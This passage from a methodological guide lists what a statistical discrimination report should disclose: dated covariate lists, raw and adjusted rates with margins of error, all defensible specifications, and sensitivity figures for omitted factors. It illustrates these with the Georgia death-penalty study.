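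2. Each covariate and the reason for it. The National Academies quote a 1989 ruling that makes listing the legitimate factors the first step in a discrimination regression. The list should carry a date earlier than the first results and should mark any later additions. For each covariate, it should explain why the decision-maker may use it, who recorded it and when, and whether group membership could have influenced it. An entry might read: "Supervisor's rating, excluded because the supervisors are accused of bias; results with the rating appear below." A report that gives only a number of covariates may be hiding a tainted one, and an undated list may mean that the analyst chose the controls after seeing the results.

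3. Raw and adjusted rates for both groups. The report should calculate them for the same cases and give a margin of error for each gap. For Georgia it could have said that the death sentence rate was 11% with a white victim and 1% with a black victim, and that the second figure rose to about 5% for comparable cases. Nobody who read that would have written "4.3 times as likely" or "6% more likely". If a report gives only an odds ratio or a p-value, readers cannot tell how large the gap is.

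4. Every defensible specification. The report should include models that weakened the finding and explain why it excluded others. Forrester suspected that Baldus had left out the full-list estimates for juries because they would not have been significant. Publishing the unstable estimates with their wide margins of error would have answered him. A single estimate, or a missing result for the largest model, suggests that the analyst may have picked a favourable one.

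5. The strength an omitted factor would need. The report should give one figure for eliminating the gap and another for making it statistically insignificant, and compare both with the strongest recorded covariate. It should also name the most plausible omitted factors and anyone who has data on them. Without these figures, "other factors may explain the gap" and "we controlled for everything relevant" are both guesses.
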